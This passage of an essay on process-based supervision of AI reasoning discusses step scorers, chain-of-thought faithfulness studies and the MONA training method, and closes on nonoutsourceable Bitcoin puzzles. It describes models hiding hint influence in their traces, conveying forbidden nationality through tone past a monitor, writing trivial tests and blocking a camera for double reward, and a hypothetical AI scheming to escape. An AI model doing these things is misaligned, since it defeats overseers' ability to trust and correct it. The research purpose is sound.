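The 85.2 comes from Fan and colleagues' method. They ask a small model to write out its thoughts about a solution, label each step, and say whether the final answer is right. During training, they reward it only for its verdict on the answer. Its step labels still improve, because a judge that examines the steps carefully is more often right about the answer. This extends what Uesato and colleagues had noticed by accident.

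Fan and colleagues also show when the method should fail. Let $D$ be whether the answer is right, $Y$ the true labels of the steps, $R$ the judge's internal representation of the solution before it starts writing, $Z$ the thoughts it writes, and $P_e$ how often its verdict is wrong. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left-hand side is how much information the written thoughts contain about which steps are correct. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct before the judge writes anything, $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of the judge's error rate, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if one knew which steps were correct. Suppose the judge starts with one bit of uncertainty and its verdict is wrong a tenth of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the step labels would leave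 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the thoughts must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If the labels would leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the thoughts contain any information about the steps.

The pencil solution is an example of this loose connection because its answer is right despite a false step. A judge that detects the false step and therefore predicts a wrong answer will lose reward. Such solutions are rare enough in mathematics that they don't spoil the training.

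In agent tasks, where an AI system searches the web or operates software, the connection is weaker. The same Qwen model that gained 25 points on ProcessBench improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error in an agent's work. Fan and colleagues explain that agents often fail because they leave something out, gather too little evidence or explore unproductively, and these failures need not involve a clearly wrong step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers commonly judge an agent's individual actions by estimating where they will eventually lead. The score then depends on results, which it was supposed to leave out.

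*PRO-Step* (2026) observes that research on process reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. But a system that answers questions from retrieved passages can reason validly from a claim that isn't in them. Its scorer therefore has to check both the evidence and the inference in each step, as it would for the verdict on the stone tool.

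In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) give two scores to each attempt by an agent that operates a computer. The outcome score is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned on a list of criteria. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for fails on outcome, but can still get full marks for process. An agent loses process points for giving up after one failed attempt or claiming a success that never happened.

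Two details of their method matter for scoring any reasoning. A model writes the criteria before it sees the agent's attempt, because a model that writes and applies them together tends to tailor them to whatever the agent did. The method also gives screenshots priority over the agent's own account of its work. Their verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. It almost never passed a failed attempt, whereas two earlier verifiers passed failed attempts at least 22% of the time.

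A process reward model is also learned from imperfect data. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a solver trained directly on step scores can find and exploit the reward model's systematic errors, raising its score without reasoning any better. One remedy is to replace the learned judgment with a mechanical check. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and uses them to train a scorer that reads ordinary mathematical prose. These labels are more dependable than a model's judgments, but the scorer is still a learned model, and no program like Lean exists for checking reasoning about sediment.

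Step scoring therefore still helps in 2026, most clearly in mathematics, although training on outcomes may be the best way to get a good step scorer.

### A plan or a hope

Screenshots show which buttons a computer agent clicks, but the only record of a model's steps in an argument is usually what the model itself wrote. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases his main objection to supervising process on this difference.

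Byrnes imagines a company that asks an AI to work out how to make cheaper LiDAR, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks, prints a step, carries it out, then thinks again and prints another. People audit some of the printouts and train the AI on their ratings. The auditors can be seen as supervising a process, because the printouts form a sequence of steps, or as supervising a series of outcomes, because each printout is the result of thinking that nobody saw.

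He argues that the proposal confuses a plan with a hope. The plan is for people to read printouts and rate them, in the hope that these describe everything relevant that happens between printouts. An AI could spend the first period of thinking on a scheme to escape onto the internet and then print whatever served the scheme. This may never happen, but nothing in the plan prevents it.

The objection applies to OpenAI's claim that process supervision "directly rewards the model for following an aligned chain-of-thought". The method directly rewards the model for *writing* a chain of thought that annotators approve of. Uesato and colleagues were more guarded, cautioning that a written trace need not represent the model's reasoning, most of which happens inside the network.

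Ought's partial answer was to limit how much hidden computation each component performs, as well as supervising the steps. A component that can do very little between printouts has little room to scheme. Byrnes acknowledges that Ought's version may depend on such a limit, but he sets that version aside and mostly discusses Holden Karnofsky's, in which the AI may think unseen for hours. He is open to the idea that a language model can't plot much in the time it takes to produce one word. However, a limit tight enough to rule out scheming might also rule out much useful thought.

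The objection applies even if the AI isn't scheming. A solver that has read the answers in the back of the puzzle book can write a sound deduction of the 7 in the middle cell, and the auditors will approve each line. But the solver has failed a goal that requires it to do its own reasoning, because it got the 7 from the book.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers can partly test whether a model's printed steps describe what it is doing. They add something to the question that is likely to sway the model and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the reasoning trace reports the influence, as a faithful one would.

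In 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* described an experiment in which the right option in every worked example was "A". This biased the models' answers, and their explanations could systematically misrepresent the reason. Those models wrote out their reasoning only because someone asked them to. One might expect models trained to reason at length to explain their answers more accurately.

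Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from DeepSeek. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, they gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them. Wrong hints make the test clearer, because a model that switches to a right answer after a hint may just have been prompted to think harder, while sound reasoning is unlikely to lead it to a wrong one.

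*Lie to Me* (2026) applies the same method to a range of openly available reasoning models. For each model, it reports the percentage of answers swayed by a hint whose trace acknowledged that hint, as judged by a Claude Sonnet model. The averages run from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint matters at least as much as the model. Averaged over the models, traces acknowledged a pull towards consistency only 34.2% of the time, but acknowledged hints about the grader 73.8% of the time, probably because such explicit hints are hard to explain away. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints but only 24.2% of the hints that invited it to flatter the user. Because faithfulness varies this much with the kind of hint, a designer evidently cannot measure it once and then rely on the result.

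Encouragingly, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives. It hypothesizes that rewards based on simple rules encourage faithful reasoning. If that is right, training on outcomes may make the steps more faithful than people would have guessed in 2022.

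These percentages cover only cases where a planted hint changed the answer, so they don't measure how often traces are unfaithful in general. Without a hint, a model can't be unfaithful in this way. But the percentages do describe the situation that worries a designer who wants an agent to do its own reasoning, in which the model has access to an answer from elsewhere and writes as though it had found the answer itself.

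### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also compare the trace with what happens inside the network. Anthropic's method, as Ingram describes it in general terms, identifies the features that make up the computation and maps the connections between them, so researchers can follow the intermediate steps between a question and an answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) includes a case in which a model worked backward from an answer that the user had suggested. This is like being told that the middle cell of a Sudoku is 7 and then looking for deductions that end in 7.

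Working backward can be legitimate. Mathematicians often start from a result they suspect is true and look for a way to reach it. This tests the result only if the search could have failed. A solver has tested the suggestion of 7 if it would have reported finding no route to that digit, but not if it would have produced some route to any digit. The same distinction applies to a person who looks up a grid and then derives it.

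Other researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a fact from a network's internal activity. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) applied them to models that had received a hint, and could predict whether a model would rationalise the hinted answer before it wrote anything. Their probes also identified cases that were hard to recognise from the trace. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* reports that, in one Qwen model, a probe at the end of the trace could consistently identify which option the hint had favoured.

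This may happen without hints. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents evidence that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. The evidence comes from probes and from altering the models' internal activity.

Experiments that alter the trace support the same conclusion. *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports that Lanham, Chen and colleagues corrupted models' traces in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and found that on many tasks the models ignored the trace when giving their conclusion. In another experiment, a researcher changed a number in the middle of an arithmetic solution by up to three, and some GPT models still arrived at the correct answer. The pencil solution looks like a natural example of this. The solver wrote that there were 5 people and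 then divided by 6, so the 6 did not come from the line above.

Some reasoning may still have taken place. The solver may have counted the six people correctly inside the network and then written the number down wrong. An experienced player can see at a glance that a cell must be 7 and write out an accurate reason afterward. The same summary cites an argument that an answer's dependence on the written text is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to be faithful. A trace can accurately describe thinking that happened elsewhere, and a model can depend on its own text in a way that a reader wouldn't guess.

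Overall, the evidence favours Byrnes. Printed steps sometimes describe what a model is doing, more often in some models and circumstances than in others, but scoring the steps does not make them describe it. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) finds that about a quarter of the papers it examined treat traces as a way of interpreting models. It recommends treating a trace as an explanation only after further checks, such as intervening inside the model to see whether the stated reasons have the effects they should. Such checks would give Byrnes something more like a plan, though nobody yet does them routinely for every answer.

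### Whose reasoning a trace records

Someone who only wants grounds for a conclusion needn't care who came up with the steps in a trace. But a good trace is stronger evidence that the model did the reasoning when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. Fan and colleagues asked another small Qwen model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to label steps with and without writing its thoughts first. It scored 63.8 on ProcessBench when it wrote them and 47.5 when it didn't, and their training method added 13.9 points with the writing but only 0.7 without it. The model evidently did work in writing that it couldn't do silently. If a model can complete a difficult grid with several pages of notes but not without them, some of the deduction very probably happened in the notes. A flawless explanation of an easy cell is much weaker evidence, because the model could have known the digit before it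 wrote the explanation.

A designer can strengthen the evidence by changing a digit halfway through the notes and letting the model continue. If the final grid changes accordingly, the model was relying on the notes. If it doesn't, the model may not have been using the notes, or it may have corrected the mistake, as a careful solver should. The continuation will usually show which, since a model that corrects a mistake tends to mention it.

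A trace can pass this test even if the agent didn't do the reasoning. If an agent copies out twenty good lines that another model supplied, a process reward model scores them as it would score the agent's own. The agent may even follow the copied lines as it fills in the grid, like a reader following someone else's proof, so that changing a line changes the result.

To find out who searched for those lines, the designer needs a record of what the agent did, including the messages it sent, the files it opened and the programs it ran. The surrounding software has to produce this record, for the same reason that Rosset and colleagues trust screenshots over an agent's report. The record won't show whether the model memorised the grid in training, because recall doesn't require a message, file or program. To test for memorisation, the designer can relabel the digits, changing every 1 to a 4, every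 4 to a 9 and so on, which keeps each deduction equally difficult. If a model solves the original grid with a perfect trace but fails on the relabelled one, it probably remembered the original.

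## Approving each step without rewarding its results

A designer with a full record of an agent's work must still decide when to score it. Ought calls training process-based when people supervise the reasoning in small pieces they understand. Other researchers use the term when an overseer, either a person or a person with AI assistants, rates each step before it has any effect, and nothing that happens later changes the agent's score for that step. Under this second definition, the reasoning behind the step can stay hidden.

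Suppose an agent studying the stone tool proposes to cut a section through the sediment. The overseer thinks this is a sensible way to look for an old burrow and gives the proposal 8 out of 10. The score stays at 8 whether the agent then finds a stain, finds nothing or brings down the side of the trench. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) would also give the proposal credit for whatever followed, even if the agent got its verdict accepted by later tampering with the evidence.

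### From approved actions to approved plans

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* begins with a worry about goal-directed machines. If they pursue their own objectives and are as smart as people, their goals may shape the future as much as ours do. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes the alternative as an agent that picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

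$$V(a) = \text{how good the operator would consider } a \text{ to be, upon reflection}$$

A goal-directed agent would instead pick whichever action it expected to produce the most utility. The formula is still informal, because someone has to define "the operator" and "upon reflection". The operator can judge an action by its likely consequences, but the actual consequences affect her judgment only to the extent that she foresees them. Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to be nearly as useful as a goal-directed one in most situations, easier to define and less sensitive to mistakes. An operator who notices a mistake can disapprove of the next action, whereas a designer who specifies a slightly wrong goal may not get a chance to correct it.

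Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, applies a similar idea to whole plans. He imagines a company that could build enormously powerful AI within a year and wants some systems that are less dangerous than its best. The company could ask these systems to "produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans", and reward a plan for making sense, whether or not it works. To raise its score by manipulation, such a system would have to manipulate a person reading a plan, which Karnofsky considers a much simpler process than everything in the world that can affect a plan's results.

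In a long exchange of comments with Karnofsky, Byrnes worked out what this would involve. As he reconstructs it, the AI thinks in a "box" with no internet connection and nobody to talk to, though it may read a stored copy of the web. It then proposes a step in the outside world, such as sending a particular email. Every so often, the developers stop it there, rate the proposal without carrying it out, and use the rating to adjust the AI. The adjustment applies only to the AI's thinking since its previous step. The rest of the time, a simple script can send the email immediately, so the AI can get a lot done without anyone approving each step.

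This is meant to keep training from reinforcing slightly underhanded behaviour. An AI might gain a little influence over someone, for example, and do better at its task as a result. If nobody notices, training reinforces the behaviour, and the AI gets bolder and better at concealing it. Training can't reinforce what the AI did during a stretch of real events if the training signal doesn't depend on what happened during that stretch.

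### The two objectives

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) and tested it. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it considers only the present step, while the overseer supplies the foresight by approving steps with their future effects in mind.

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards the action

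$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right] \right)$$

where $r(s_i, a)$ is the reward for the present step, $r_j$ is the reward for a later step $j$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces the sum of later rewards:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

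Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Both formulas account for the action's future effects. Ordinary training measures these by the rewards the agent later collects, which can include rewards from a strategy that nobody anticipated, whereas MONA relies on the overseer's estimate.

Suppose an agent must write a program that checks Sudoku grids, then fill in a grid for the program to check. It can write a thorough check, which covers rows, columns and boxes, or a lax one that covers only rows. The overseer rates the thorough check 0.5 and the lax one 0.4, because she thinks the lax one is correct but a little incomplete. The agent then gets a reward of 1 if its grid passes. It can deduce a correct grid with probability 0.6. With the lax check, it can write each row's missing digits in any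 order and pass every time.

| First action | Approval | Best expected reward for the grid | Ordinary score for the first action | MONA score for the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough check | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Lax check | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Given the same ratings from the overseer, ordinary training with no discount for later rewards favours the lax check followed by the nonsense grid, while MONA favours the thorough check. To make ordinary training favour the thorough check, she would have to rate it more than 0.4 above the lax one, which she probably wouldn't do unless she foresaw the exploit. With MONA, she only has to rate the thorough check higher by any amount, and she doesn't need to suspect anything to do that.

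The overseer's ratings still have to favour the right step, though. An overseer who likes short programs might rate the lax check 0.6, and then MONA would favour it too. If the agent ever faces a lax check, MONA also gives it an incentive to hand in the nonsense grid, which earns 1 instead of 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking "multi-step" when the payoff requires at least two steps and no single one is sufficient, and MONA is a remedy only for that kind. An agent that can get full marks in a single step by copying the grid from the back of the book has as much incentive to do so as before.

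A general proof, using the causal diagrams that also underlie path-specific objectives, shows that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state and its present rewards, but nothing later. Approval is one of the present rewards, so the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking now.

### Three small worlds

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for each method. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had only two steps.

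In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A second, fixed model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have been too good at these problems to improve much. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times and then a wrong program that passed. It earned high measured reward but did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers trained each version ten times.

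The second environment concerned loan applications. The model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In this invented data, nationality always matched the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. The model gained 1 for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The MONA model reached roughly that level. The ordinary model exceeded it by learning to convey nationality through tone, for instance by dwelling on missing information when the applicant's nationality was one tied to rejection. A monitor that penalised references to nationality detected almost no such references in either model's summaries.

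To confirm this, the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't. They also once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. So the hidden signals weren't simply a response to the monitor.

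The third environment was a four-by-four grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and collect twice the reward. The researchers varied how many steps of reward were counted when training each action. With only one step, as in MONA, the agent did the intended task, but with enough steps it learned to block the camera. In a separate experiment, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training made it stop. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't just keep it from discovering the trick.

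These results are good evidence that the mechanism works where the exploit needs a first step that the overseer has no reason to prefer. They are weaker evidence about difficult tasks. In the grid, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly, and real overseers seldom have such a policy. Adding noise to the approval made the agent less likely to do the intended task unless it was trained to look further ahead, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. A further environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because the ordinary agents never settled into the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

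### An approver who looks at results

MONA loses its advantage if the overseer bases her approval on a step's results. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by whether a fixed copy of the model reached the correct decision after reading it. The agent had no influence over the copy's training, so the two couldn't develop a private code. The agent still learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because the copy responded to tone.

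They describe a range of ways to give approval. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help her finish the task herself, but this rules out any plan she couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better for her to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. She could also consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But a trader who spots the hidden nationality may correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer will then approve the exploit without knowing why it looks promising. At the far end, she lets the agent finish the task in the real world and bases her approval on the reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

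In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, began testing less perfect overseers by replacing the calculated approval in the camera game with two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability of intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability of hacking. The approval is the first estimate minus the second.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
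|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released, and only the last row is new. The agent in that row trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and most of the new results come from single runs. Its zero is therefore not very reassuring, since, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might make the agent competent, or it might bring the camera trick back.

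### Approval for asking someone else

None of these versions requires the agent to do its own reasoning. On Byrnes's reading, an AI could brainstorm unobserved in a box for five hours, then propose a single email, and this would still count as process-based. The box prevents some delegation, since the AI can't consult people or systems outside it. But the AI could run a Sudoku solver if the box contained one, or find the grid in its stored copy of the web, and the overseer would rate only the resulting proposal.

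Outside the box, the overseer may want the agent to delegate. If the agent proposes sending the grid to a stronger AI system, an overseer who cares about getting a correct grid will think this an excellent idea, and $r^A$ will be high. MONA then rewards delegation that she expects to work, whereas ordinary training rewards delegation that does work. She could refuse to approve such steps, but then the own-reasoning goal would depend on her refusal, which MONA doesn't provide or require.

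MONA does help against delegation that takes secret preparation. For example, an agent could save a solver under an innocent file name at the second step and run it at the ninth. Ordinary training would credit the second step with some of the reward for the finished grid. Under MONA, the reward for saving the file depends only on what the overseer thinks of that step at the time, so the agent gains nothing from preparing the shortcut unless she likes that step. But if the solver is already on the computer at the ninth step, the agent has the usual incentive to run it.

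### What the agent might come to want

Byrnes accepts that the method keeps training from reinforcing underhanded behaviour, but he doubts that solving this narrow problem helps much, because the learned goal can differ from the training signal. An AI with hours to think before each proposal will do better if it plans ahead, sets itself subgoals, invents new strategies, knows what it is confused about and can work out how an audit would go. If it also had long-term aims, it could use those abilities to make its next proposal the first step in a long scheme of its own.

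The AI might acquire such aims because the overseer rates proposals partly by their likely consequences. The AI and the overseer will often expect the same consequences, so an AI that proposes what she will approve and one that tries to bring about what she hopes for will earn similar scores in training. If an agent at the trench scores well for proposals that would help settle the tool's origin, it may come to want the question settled, and it could still want that after the overseer has decided to close the dig.

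In the exchange with Byrnes, Karnofsky agreed that this could happen but thought it noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended results. He also suggested that misleading correlations might do less harm when training rewards approval. Byrnes replied that this would only mean that outcome-based training is even worse. Both could be right, since Karnofsky is comparing two methods and Byrnes wants to know whether either is safe.

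MONA removes the incentive that training would otherwise give for multi-step hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still pursue such hacks for another reason, for example because its developers had given it a character that inclined it to. An agent could also happen to carry out the first half of an exploit because that half looked good in its own right, then complete it once the second half would be rewarded. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for exploits, which seems fair. Their experiments can't show how likely a model is to have longer-term aims, because a model that takes only two steps has little use for such aims.

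### Good steps that look ordinary

Byrnes's stronger complaint is that an AI trained this way may not achieve much. He compares it to an employee who doesn't care whether the project succeeds, only how the next proposal would look if the boss happened to audit it. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers its steel. This might be the right question, but the boss hasn't followed the project, and she would have to recognise the proposal as the useful one among perhaps a million similar ones. To do that reliably, she might have to repeat much of the work.

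One reply is that developers need to audit only some of the steps, so they could spend weeks on each. Farquhar and colleagues suggest evaluating steps through tournaments or entire research projects. They also point out that judging a plan is usually easier than devising it. The agent could explain its proposal first, which would give the overseer some of the missing context. However, the agent benefits from the overseer's approval, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations make single-step hacking more likely.

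Investigations are even harder to approve, because their value depends on what the AI doesn't know. In another of Byrnes's examples, the AI working on cheaper LiDAR says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit for laser pulses, and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor knows whether she is unsure about the limit, but she can't tell whether the AI is. It may already know the answer and have learned that saying it is unsure gets its requests approved.

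The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in the trench. An agent that is unsure how the stone tool got there can write the same proposal to cut a section as an agent that already knows. An overseer can therefore reward investigations that seem likely to resolve someone's uncertainty, but she can't specifically reward those that resolve the agent's own uncertainty unless she can reliably inspect its beliefs.

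A designer could get around this by letting training look a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts the real rewards over the next $M$ steps and uses approval for anything later. If cutting the section and reading the result both fit within $M$ steps, training rewards a useful investigation for what it finds, whatever the overseer thought beforehand. But training then also rewards any exploit that fits within $M$ steps. In the camera game, looking further ahead tended to improve performance and to make hacking more likely.

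### Good steps that look wrong

The computer program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the 37th, that looked like a blunder to top players. After the game, they understood that it was brilliant. An overseer rating it in advance would have disapproved. Byrnes argues that an AI trained on approval will never take actions that are good for reasons its overseers can't follow, and that thorough audits with AI assistance reduce this problem but don't remove it. He thinks the problem could limit such an AI so much that it can't do anything significant. He admits that his conclusion depends on his assumptions about how future AI will work, and worries that his objections have good answers.

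Farquhar and colleagues offer a partial answer. Suppose the approval for each action is an accurate estimate of how well a particular expert would do from the position it leads to. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that does this at every step does at least as well as the expert overall, so MONA can in principle produce an agent that is better than any human. But the proof depends on accurate estimates, and experts misjudged the position that the 37th move led to.

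They concede that MONA would probably not have found that move, but argue that Go is a special case because its rules define winning perfectly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Where the reward is flawed, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which. Christiano illustrates the resulting choice with an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way and gives an argument nobody can follow. People can agree and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what such an AI could do. Farquhar and colleagues would refuse only when the stakes are high enough. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable, since developers could still mostly detect and correct misbehaviour in the AI systems of the time.

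A designer who wants the agent to do its own reasoning has a particular reason to dislike this trade. If the agent finds a valid deduction for the middle cell, it has met the goal, but the step may earn little approval if it is too intricate for the overseer to follow. She may give more approval to asking a stronger system, which fails the goal, because she understands that step.

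## Tasks and scores that make delegation unprofitable

A designer who can't rely on an overseer to disapprove of asking a stronger system for help can try to make asking unprofitable. Suppose Anna enters a Sudoku contest with a prize of $100. Solving the grid would take an evening that she values at $30, and Ben would solve it for $10, paid in advance. If she only wants money, she hires Ben, which leaves her with $90 instead of $70. Now suppose there is a 45% chance that Ben will enter the solution under his own name and take the prize. Hiring him is then worth $55 − $10 = $45 on average, which is less than $70, so she solves the grid herself.

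Anna still has an outcome goal, so she would go back to hiring Ben if he became more honest or her evenings became more valuable. An agent that wants to solve the grid itself has no use for Ben's solution, even if he works for free and never steals. Here, an objective is non-outsourceable if handing the work over either fails to satisfy it or satisfies it only at a loss. A designer usually has more control over how profitable delegation is than over what an agent wants, so it is useful to know how much can be achieved by changing profitability alone.

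### Why mining pools can hand out work

Cryptographers have worked out exact versions of this idea for Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central bank. About every ten minutes, one of the computers known as miners wins the right to add new transactions to a public record, and receives newly created coins. The competition is a search. A hash function $H$ turns any input into a number that looks random, here between 0 and 1, and nobody knows a better way to find an input with a very small output than to keep trying. Miller (2016), in *Provable Security for Cryptocurrencies*, gives the winning condition as

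$$H(\textit{puz} \,\|\, m \,\|\, r) < 2^{-d}$$

where $\|$ joins pieces of text end to end. The text $\textit{puz}$ depends on the previous winner's solution. The payload $m$ contains the new transactions and the miner's public key, which determines who receives the coins. The miner varies $r$ until the output is small enough, and $d$ sets the difficulty. When Miller was writing, a win took about $2^{70}$ attempts.

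If the network has one win every ten minutes, a miner with a hundred-thousandth of its computing power would win about once in 23 months. Many miners join a pool and share the rewards to get a steadier income. The pool's operator doesn't need to trust them. She gives every member a payload containing her own public key and asks for "shares", which are values of $r$ whose outputs are fairly small but usually not small enough to win. If she accepts any output below $2^{-20}$, a member needs about a million attempts to find each share, so she can measure his work by counting his shares. The work is useless to anyone else because putting a different key in the payload changes every output. A member who finds a winning $r$ can withhold it, but he can't collect the coins himself.

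Miller, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles to Discourage Bitcoin Mining Coalitions*, argue that mining pools are so common because the puzzle gives them a way to enforce cooperation. The largest pool had recently passed half of the network's computing power, enough to let its operator rewrite the record of payments. Miller and colleagues also worried about hosted mining, in which customers pay a company to mine for them.

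The Sudoku contest could make the same mistake by using each entrant's name to generate a different grid for her. This is a sensible way to stop people copying their neighbours, but it also makes hiring help safer. Anna can give her grid to a stranger without worrying that he will enter the solution himself, because it would be wrong for any other name. If all entrants got the same grid and wrote their names on the form afterwards, the stranger could enter the solution as his own.

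### Letting the hired worker keep the prize

Miller and colleagues likewise let the miner fill in the payload $m$ after winning. But they can't simply leave $m$ out of the search, because the winner has to publish the solution, and anyone who saw it could then attach a different key. The solver therefore needs a secret, and must be able to use a small part of it without revealing the rest.

In Miller's construction, the secret is a long list of random strings. The miner hashes them together in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value remains, called the digest. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the random strings are its leaves. Given the digest, anyone can check that a particular leaf belongs to the tree by looking at the few hashes along its branch. The search then works like this:

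1. The miner picks a random number $s$ and computes $h = H(\textit{puz} \,\|\, s \,\|\, \textit{digest})$, which selects $q$ of the leaves.
2. The miner collects those leaves and their branches, written $\sigma_h$, and wins if $H(\textit{puz} \,\|\, s \,\|\, \sigma_h)$ is below the target. If not, the miner returns to the first step with a new $s$.
3. After a win, the miner chooses a payload $m$ and computes $h' = H(\textit{puz} \,\|\, m \,\|\, \textit{digest})$, which selects $4q'$ other leaves. Revealing any $q'$ of these, with their branches, signs the payload.

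The payload isn't used until the third step. A hired worker can therefore replace the operator's payload with his own, and *A Survey on Consensus Mechanisms and Mining Strategy Management in Blockchain Networks* (2018) notes that nobody will detect the replacement. An onlooker can't do the same, because a different payload selects different leaves and the winner hasn't revealed enough leaves for the onlooker to sign it.

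Giving the worker only some of the leaves doesn't protect the operator, because a share large enough to make him useful is more than enough to take the prize. Suppose each attempt needs 20 leaves and the worker has a third of the tree. He will have all 20 about once in 3.5 billion attempts. The rest of the time, he must abandon the attempt or ask the operator, who then does much of the work herself. But a third of the leaves is enough to steal the prize. If a signature takes 270 leaves, the payload selects 1,080, of which he can expect to have about 360. By Miller's bound, the chance that he has fewer than 270 is below 1 in 20,000.

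Miller defines weak nonoutsourceability to cover any arrangement between an operator and a worker, however elaborate. Let $t_e$ be the number of attempts that the arrangement is worth to the operator, and let $P(t_e)$ be the chance that so many attempts include a winner. For every arrangement that gets her more than her own work would, there must be a dishonest way for the worker to behave such that

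$$\Pr[\text{the worker gets a winning solution for his own payload}] \;\ge\; p_s \cdot P(t_e)$$

He must need little more time than an honest worker, and the operator must be unable to tell from their dealings that he isn't one. Miller proves that if the operator does less than a fraction $\eta$ of the effective work, $p_s$ is at least about $(1-\eta)/2$ for the Merkle tree construction. If she does less than a tenth, that is 0.45, the figure that deterred Anna from hiring Ben. The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random and counts only hashing as work. The operator still has some chance of being paid, because she may also have a winning solution, in which case they race to publish.

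The operator can still try to catch the thief afterwards. She and the worker might agree that every $s$ he tries will begin with the same secret digits. If a published solution contains this watermark, she knows who found it and can sue him or ruin his reputation. A strongly nonoutsourceable puzzle must also make a stolen solution look just like one that somebody found independently, even to an operator who remembers everything the worker sent her. Miller does this by letting the winner encrypt the published solution and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the solution is valid and reveals nothing else about it.

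These proofs take effort to compute, so Miller suggests that honest miners could publish their solutions unencrypted instead. That seems to weaken the disguise, because if nearly all honest miners did this, an encrypted solution would look suspicious, although it still wouldn't identify the thief.

### Deposits, lawsuits and reputations

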